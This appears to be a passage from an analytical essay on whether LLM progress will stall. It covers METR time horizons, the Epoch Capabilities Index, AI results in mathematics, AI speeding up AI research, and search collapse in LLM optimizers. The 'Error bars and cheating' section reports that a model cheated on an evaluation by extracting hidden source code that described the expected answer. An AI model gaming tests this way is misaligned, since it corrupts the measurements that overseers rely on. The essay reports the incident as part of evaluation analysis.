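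These sums are large for research but small for the AI industry. AMI and SSI together raised about $4 billion, roughly 0.5% of what the large cloud companies were on course to invest in 2026. That is far below the 25% that the rival needed in the earlier example. However, the example assumed that every billion dollars buys the same progress, while early research is often cheap.

Sutskever thinks researchers can show that a new idea works without the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom, used two GPUs. The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compares to about two current ones. He also argues that his company, SSI, has more computing power for research than one would expect from its funding, because its larger competitors use so much of theirs to serve customers.

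Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. He also argued that researchers became convinced of the transformer's importance gradually, as it kept working at larger and larger scales, so a company with 50 promising ideas might not be able to tell which is the next transformer.

Patel's objections make a delay plausible, but a permanent trap is much less plausible. A few billion dollars should be enough to test whether an approach works at small scale, and a company with good results could then ask for more.

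### What would show that a better approach exists?

The most convincing evidence would be a system that is worse than an LLM at small scale but improves faster as computing power grows. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, an LLM's loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178). Suppose a new design has twice that loss at 10²⁰ operations, but its loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.25). The two are level when computing power has grown by a factor r such that

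r^(0.25 − 0.178) = 2

which gives r ≈ 15,000, or about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Below that, a benchmark would always favor the LLM. But researchers could measure the steeper slope with runs of between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations, the largest of which uses a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of a 10²⁶-operation run. They would need to tune both designs equally well, and as Mlodozeniec and Frei found, long extrapolations from small runs can be badly wrong.

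World models and robots don't predict text, so researchers can't compare them with LLMs by loss. Researchers could instead give both systems an unfamiliar task, such as a new video game or an unusual piece of laboratory equipment, and record how much practice each needs to reach a given standard. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever would all expect their preferred systems to need much less practice than LLMs. For Sutton's approach, the test should continue for months and retest earlier tasks, to check that the system keeps learning without forgetting them. The LLM should be allowed notes and occasional retraining, because developers already have both.

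A steeper curve in a small experiment would give funders who compare slopes instead of scores a reason to invest in the new system before it overtook LLMs. It would not prove that the system could reach general human ability.

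## What measurements of capability show

Test results up to late 2026 show that progress had not stopped, though arguments about optimisers, chips and funding can show that it might. The two attempts to put general progress on one graph that get the most attention come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Epoch AI. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index.

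### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI agent, a model with tools for running code and using files, then attempts each task six times.

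METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t = h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

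The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

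### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

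METR then built a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, is a fair summary of the situation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

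The earlier doubling times in the table come from METR (2026), which compared its original task suite with the larger one it adopted in January.

| Models and task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019, January 2026 suite | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Recent models, November 2026 suite | 3.6 months | 10× |

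The growth rate has probably risen, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. For models since 2023, switching to the January suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is only just compatible with the older one, whose interval ran from 129 to 211 days. Some of the latest increase may also come from the new tasks.

Even METR's own staff have underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

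### Error bars and cheating

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023, so one high estimate can't show that the pace has changed. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

The main reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When a model completes nearly everything, METR has to guess its horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. This mostly widens the error bars, whereas benchmark saturation usually makes progress look slower than it is. It also makes the results depend more on how METR analyses them. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting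 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

Cheating also makes models' capability harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives the best guide to useful work, and it puts the model at about the level of Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

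The November suite has more long tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

### Are the tasks too easy?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes part of this. It acknowledges that a program can score all the tasks in the older suites, that mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and that the people it times are new to the task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

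These are good reasons not to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would be unchanged. The error would produce false growth only if it were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is possible in the November suite, where people estimated most of the human times instead of measuring them.

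In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate, arguing that the main problem with these systems is reliability, which a test with such a low threshold doesn't measure. The horizon is much shorter at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, it was about four hours, compared with at least 16 at 50%. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates on its tasks. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

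METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in time horizons in fields other than software, though from very different starting points. Time horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a couple of years. At first every model scores near zero, and later every model scores near 100%. No single test can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. They assume that a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D, gets a score of about

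1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0, a hard one has D = 2, and α is 1 for both. A model with C = 1 scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If a newer model takes only the hard test and scores 88%, its capability must be 4, and we can infer that it would score about 98% on the easy one. The old and new models never need to take the same test, as long as enough models in between have taken both.

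The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the index combines 37 benchmarks.

A common scale also lets researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency. If ten times as much training compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and models trained with the same compute score 7.8 points higher each year, then the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^0.78, or about six, each year. Those two inputs are invented, but Ho and colleagues did estimate a sixfold annual fall. Their method requires the training compute of each model, which outsiders often have to guess. Kaplan has since disclosed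 that public estimates for Claude models were typically too high. If the error is larger for recent models, efficiency has improved faster than Ho and colleagues estimated.

### What the index shows

The table gives some of the scores that Epoch AI has published, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Release | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
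| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that growth became 90% faster from April 2024. It also finds that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. People were reporting during this period that progress had begun to stall.

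After the change, the line is nearly straight. Ramez Naam, an investor and author, offers a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to what METR measured.

Scores barely rose between April and July 2026, but a few months is too short a period to detect a pause in progress. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, Fable 5 scored only 0.8 points more in June, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5's score in July. At the usual rate, scores rise only 3.5 points in three months, while the interval around each score is about six points wide.

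Evidence from inside the companies suggests that progress has sped up again. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. This second speed-up is harder to see in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the results from released models could reflect a one-off jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

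Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any of these graphs can show acceleration. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 155 points is as large an improvement as going from 130 to 135, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. As with IQ, the spacing between scores depends on the statistical model. He also suggests that the way people build benchmarks could have caused the speed-ups in both the ECI and METR's horizons, in which case the two aren't independent evidence of acceleration.

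Lewis is right that a different scale could make a speed-up disappear. But it couldn't turn a flat line into a rising one, because any sensible scale keeps the models in the same order. The index is therefore better evidence against a stall than against a slowdown.

### Mathematics since 2024

Mathematics is the clearest case of rapid progress, partly because the answers to its open problems can't be in the training data. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students.

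Models took only slightly longer to start solving research problems. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. In early 2026, models proved several minor conjectures. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

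Then, in the autumn, models solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. An OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The first computer-checkable version of that proof had 17.4 million lines. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

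Famous results show what the best models can do, but not how often they succeed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they don't. Patel writes that models have produced hundreds of important results that experts had spent decades trying to reach, but the success rate also depends on how many problems the models tried. If a model solved 50 out of 1,000 open problems, its 5% success rate would be a terrible exam score but an extraordinary result on problems that experts had failed to solve.

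### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord accepts that AI is automating proof but thinks proof is not the deepest part of mathematics. Calculators and computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and programs such as Mathematica later took over much of the manipulation of formulas. Once proof is automated too, the work that remains is choosing which questions to ask and opening new fields, as mathematicians did when they invented probability theory or the geometry of curved spaces.

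Ord argues that questions are important. The mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would need to be told which ones were worth proving. He adds that a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. This point is less convincing, because the number of bits measures how much there is to specify, which can be small even when the answer is hard to find. Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a single bit, and mathematicians have spent 167 years looking for it.

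Ord published his essay in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, but those results don't refute it, since people had asked the question in both cases. He says there is very little evidence either way on whether models can ask good questions, because nobody has a good benchmark for it, and that AI may soon learn to ask them too.

Thane Ruthenis makes a stronger claim, that the AI results up to and including Navier–Stokes are "conceptually stale". In his view, they were counterexamples and other constructions that took enormous labour to assemble, but from known parts and by known methods. His best evidence is that, as far as he can tell, models produced no original concepts, even minor ones, before they solved a Millennium Prize problem. A new idea can be small, so one might have expected some to appear earlier.

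Patel grants Ord's argument and replies that, if models can't ask powerful questions or find new fields, they solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also recalls asking Dario Amodei two years earlier why language models, with all their knowledge, never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. They now do this routinely in mathematics, so at least one ability that sceptics had said was missing has appeared without a new paradigm.

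"Laborious" can also be misleading if it suggests blind search. Anthropic's Fable model helped to show that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao observed in July 2026 that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The Riemann hypothesis also fits Ruthenis's description less easily than the earlier results, since a counterexample could only have disproved it. Its proof might still combine known methods in a new way. Claude could remove 99.6% of the lines in the first version, which shows that this version was very inefficient but not whether the remaining lines contain a new concept.

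A participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's argument points out that when a great mathematician does original work, other experts need weeks or months to absorb it because they have to learn new concepts. Experts with the right background could see at once what the model had done in the AI proofs. Researchers could make the dispute more testable by recording how long specialists take to understand AI and human proofs of similar importance, and whether they later use any of the proofs' new definitions in their own work.

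For the LLM Valley argument, the mathematics record is strong evidence against a stall and weaker evidence against a permanent gap. Models might keep proving famous conjectures for years without ever inventing anything like probability theory. But the proposed gap is now much narrower than the one sceptics described in 2022, and a system that never closes it can still do work that the best mathematicians failed to do for over a century.

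### Consistency, perception and guessing

Measures of consistency look less impressive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

If Astra's mistakes were random and independent, it would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt. It may instead fail some questions every time and be unreliable on others. In either case, a user can't safely let it do a long job made up of such steps unsupervised.

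Models are also weak at visual perception, which probably explains much of why METR's time horizons for visual computer use were so short in 2025. Longer reasoning may not help much, because a model that has misread a diagram will reason from the wrong facts.

A poor score on one date is little evidence about the trend, because scores on new tests can rise quickly. The best result on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of extremely hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

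Accuracy alone doesn't show what a model does when it doesn't know a fact, so testers need to count guesses separately. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 16, it has guessed on 24 of the 40 it didn't answer correctly, or 60%. A model with the same accuracy that gave only 2 wrong answers and said it didn't know 38 times would have a rate of 5%, and its answers would be much easier to trust. But a low rate isn't enough to make a model good, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

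### Messy work

Tests with clear instructions and automatic scoring leave out much of what people do at work. To cover some of it, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge whether they would be useful. None of the designs was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did improve somewhat at evaluation design. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

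Newer models have also done better at an open-ended engineering task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each further 1% gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from the spring of 2026, gained about 1% and 1.5%, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports.

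*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is the broadest test of professional work and one of the hardest. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, and the best model scored 12%. Kan et al. chose difficult tasks to make the benchmark last, so the score reflects the difficulty of the tasks more than how far models are from human ability.

The most serious challenge to METR's graph comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data on the work that employees of AI companies give to their models. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the gap is growing.

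OpenAI's own figures look much better at first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. But both accounts can be right. If we put METR's curve through the middle of each time range, we get these horizons:

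| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. This supports Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold and differs from METR's finding that the two horizons grow together. But a curve through two points is crude, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data.

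The tasks may also have changed, because researchers give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. No agent can succeed at a task the researcher described badly. Success also depends on the type of work as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

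### Which abilities have sped up?

The evidence of acceleration is strongest for software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures and found a clear change around the time reasoning models arrived, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Models seem to be improving more slowly at doing everyday research tasks reliably and at judging or designing research, though each conclusion rests on about a year of data or less. In METR's 2025 figures, models were far less capable at visual computer use than at software tasks, but METR found similar exponential growth across fields.

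There are hardly any measures of some of the abilities that matter most to the dispute, such as asking good questions, inventing concepts, choosing a research direction and learning a job over several months. METR has too few tasks that depend on judgement to predict how fast models will improve at them. The existing graphs would look much the same whether models were getting better at such work quickly, slowly or not at all.

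## How far AI systems speed up AI research

Language models now do much of the work of building their successors. If the easy improvements to LLMs run out, AI systems might find the harder ones fast enough to keep progress going. They might also help people develop a rival to LLMs. The field version of the LLM Valley argument assumes this won't happen in time.

### A model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power that a given ability requires. Tadepalli's equation for the speed of software progress included research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K. Adding a term for ideas getting harder to find gives

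speed = c × L^0.55 × K^0.45 × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The larger β is, the more each past improvement slows the search for the next. If L and K stay fixed, progress slows with every doubling of A.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the developer run roughly twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The speed is then proportional to A^(0.55 − β), which rises as A grows if β is below 0.55 and falls if β is above it. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

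| β | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 13% less time than the last | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 0.55 | the same time | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.75 | 15% more time than the last | 13.9 months | 81 months |

The feedback accelerates progress in the top row, holds it steady in the middle row and dies out in the bottom row, though even there efficiency keeps rising. In the top row, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 31 months, so some limit that it leaves out would have to stop this. Feedback that only holds progress steady still makes a large difference, because with β = 0.55 and a fixed number of human researchers alone, the ten doublings would take about 32 years.

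Nobody has a good estimate of β. According to METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also modelled whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, in July 2026.

The table also assumes complete automation. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists this as one possible constraint on OpenAI's progress.

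### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the feedback is today comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items.

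METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the calculation includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

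METR's overall estimate is less precise than the index. It puts speed on well-specified tasks at about twice that of the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that some disagreement remained within the team.

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster and so cannot explain the acceleration. It attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI by itself would then account for less than a doubling of research speed. If AI caused 60% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.4 times its old speed without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.4 to reach 2. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI has mostly assisted people and has done little fully autonomous research so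 far.

The team also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and found none that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has limited confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

In a report available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explained why its estimate might be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, because factors other than AI helped Anthropic, or because the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

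Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would give competitors a road map. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

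METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them. It still contradicted Anthropic, saying that the company's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What the companies report about themselves

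In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR called such answers hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a similar staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. In the equation above, 12 times as much labour with fixed compute would make research 3.9 times as fast, about twice the speed-up that METR found from all causes together.

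Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the *R&D Automation Index*, which is meant to measure the work more directly, in September 2026 as one of three sets of figures that developers could publish. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least did large parts under close direction on more than 90% of the work, and that it did none of the work entirely without people.

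Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude may misjudge how much Claude models contributed, but the same bias would affect every month, so the rise in the index is more believable than its level in any one month.

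The index doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time, and now took none, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks. A task also counts the same whether or not it leads to a breakthrough. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the first 26%, which seems optimistic.

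OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October, the median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day at list prices, up from about $600 in August. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

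These figures measure what goes into research, so if an agent spends eight hours on something a person could do in one, those hours still count as a full day's work. OpenAI itself warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them.

A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation is more informative. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In the equation above, losing 30% of compute slows research by 15%, and losing 40% of labour slows it by 24%. To make up for these losses, the agents would have to make research 1.17 and 1.32 times as fast, respectively. These figures are a rough conversion of answers to a hypothetical question and are subject to METR's objections to surveys, but they are far more modest than a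 12-fold gain in productivity.

People at OpenAI also still supply most of the ideas. iXBT reports that researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In pretraining, staff worked out some solutions with the company's Codex agent, and one researcher said important ideas had come from it. Another researcher thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

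### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel used to argue that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November 2026, he wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years off. His main reason was how quickly models had started solving open problems in mathematics.

Models' weakness at inventing theories matters a lot in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding more than a long list of settled conjectures. Patel argues that AI companies want a training recipe that works more than they want understanding, and that deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Someone who patiently tried thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore contribute a lot to AI, even though the same approach would contribute little to mathematics.

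The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because attention was already well known. If he is right, an AI system that ran continuously and had read every paper might have found it sooner.

Patel thinks AI models only need to be good at AI research, because the systems they built would be better at everything else. He doesn't claim that models are already good at most jobs, and points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

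Cindy Wu objected that this skips the hardest part, choosing what to measure. A system that searches for higher scores will often raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, so someone has to turn a vague goal into a measure that is hard to game. She thinks designing such measures is most of the work of building general AI.

Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss on unseen text. Others would be how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that methods tend to spread well beyond the tests they were developed on. The transformer's inventors, for example, wanted better translation, and developers first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code.

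Patel's argument about methods is convincing. Training a model on mathematics may not make it a better editor, but a training method discovered on mathematics can work for editing if developers find a way to reward good edits. Wu's objection applies to that condition. AI systems can search for improvements to pretraining without much help because the measure of success is settled. Before they can do the same for judgement, taste and months-long projects, someone has to devise a test, and METR found in 2026 that models were only beginning to design useful evaluations.

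### Scarce experiments

An AI researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish. The equation at the start of this section treats labour and compute as fairly good substitutes, so 100 times as much labour with the same chips makes research 12.6 times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of each, a better equation is

speed = 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45/K)

where L and K both start at 1. It describes a project that spends 55% of its time on people's work and 45% waiting for experiments. Unlimited labour now makes research only 2.2 times as fast.

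If staff at Anthropic are 12 times as productive, this version gives a speed-up of 2.0, close to METR's estimate. The match may well be a coincidence, since the productivity figure is unreliable and METR didn't credit AI with the whole acceleration. But if the second equation is right, Anthropic has already gained nearly all the benefit it can get from more AI labour without more chips.

The limit could rise if more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, or if AI researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. METR did not find a bottleneck in experiment compute, which is some evidence against the second equation, at least for the coming year. However, the Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI expects the pace of its experiments to depend more and more on available compute.

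### Do AI researchers get stuck too?

Patel's patient searcher might find thousands of improvements that are all variations on the same few ideas, and so get stuck in a local optimum of its own. In *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in systems where a language model proposes a solution, receives a score and uses the score to make its next proposal. They tested these systems on designing molecules, choosing which points of a network to monitor, and writing fast GPU code, which is itself part of AI research.

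They distinguish a candidate, which is one complete solution such as a particular program, from a principle, which is the design idea that a family of candidates shares. For example, one principle for speeding up attention on a GPU is to pad the data into a single large matrix multiplication, and another is to split it into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. A model can write dozens of different programs that all use the first principle.

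To count the principles still in use, they took the best candidates of a run and computed

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of candidates that follow each principle. If 50 molecules divide evenly between two basic structures, N is 2. If 49 have one structure and a single molecule has the other, N is only 1.1.

A run showed strong evidence of collapse if N was low, the best score had stopped improving with at least 30% of the budget unused, and a much better solution was known. For GPU code, "much better" meant an expert's program was at least twice as fast. Of 161 runs, 78.3% showed some evidence of collapse and 55.3% showed strong evidence.

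The usual remedies did little to prevent collapse. Ran and colleagues made the models' output more random, combined several models and let them search the web, but 53.8% of 65 molecule runs still showed strong evidence of it. Telling a model about a better principle helped only in some runs. One system was supposed to revise its principles whenever a result differed from its prediction, so it kept a bad approach that performed as badly as predicted.

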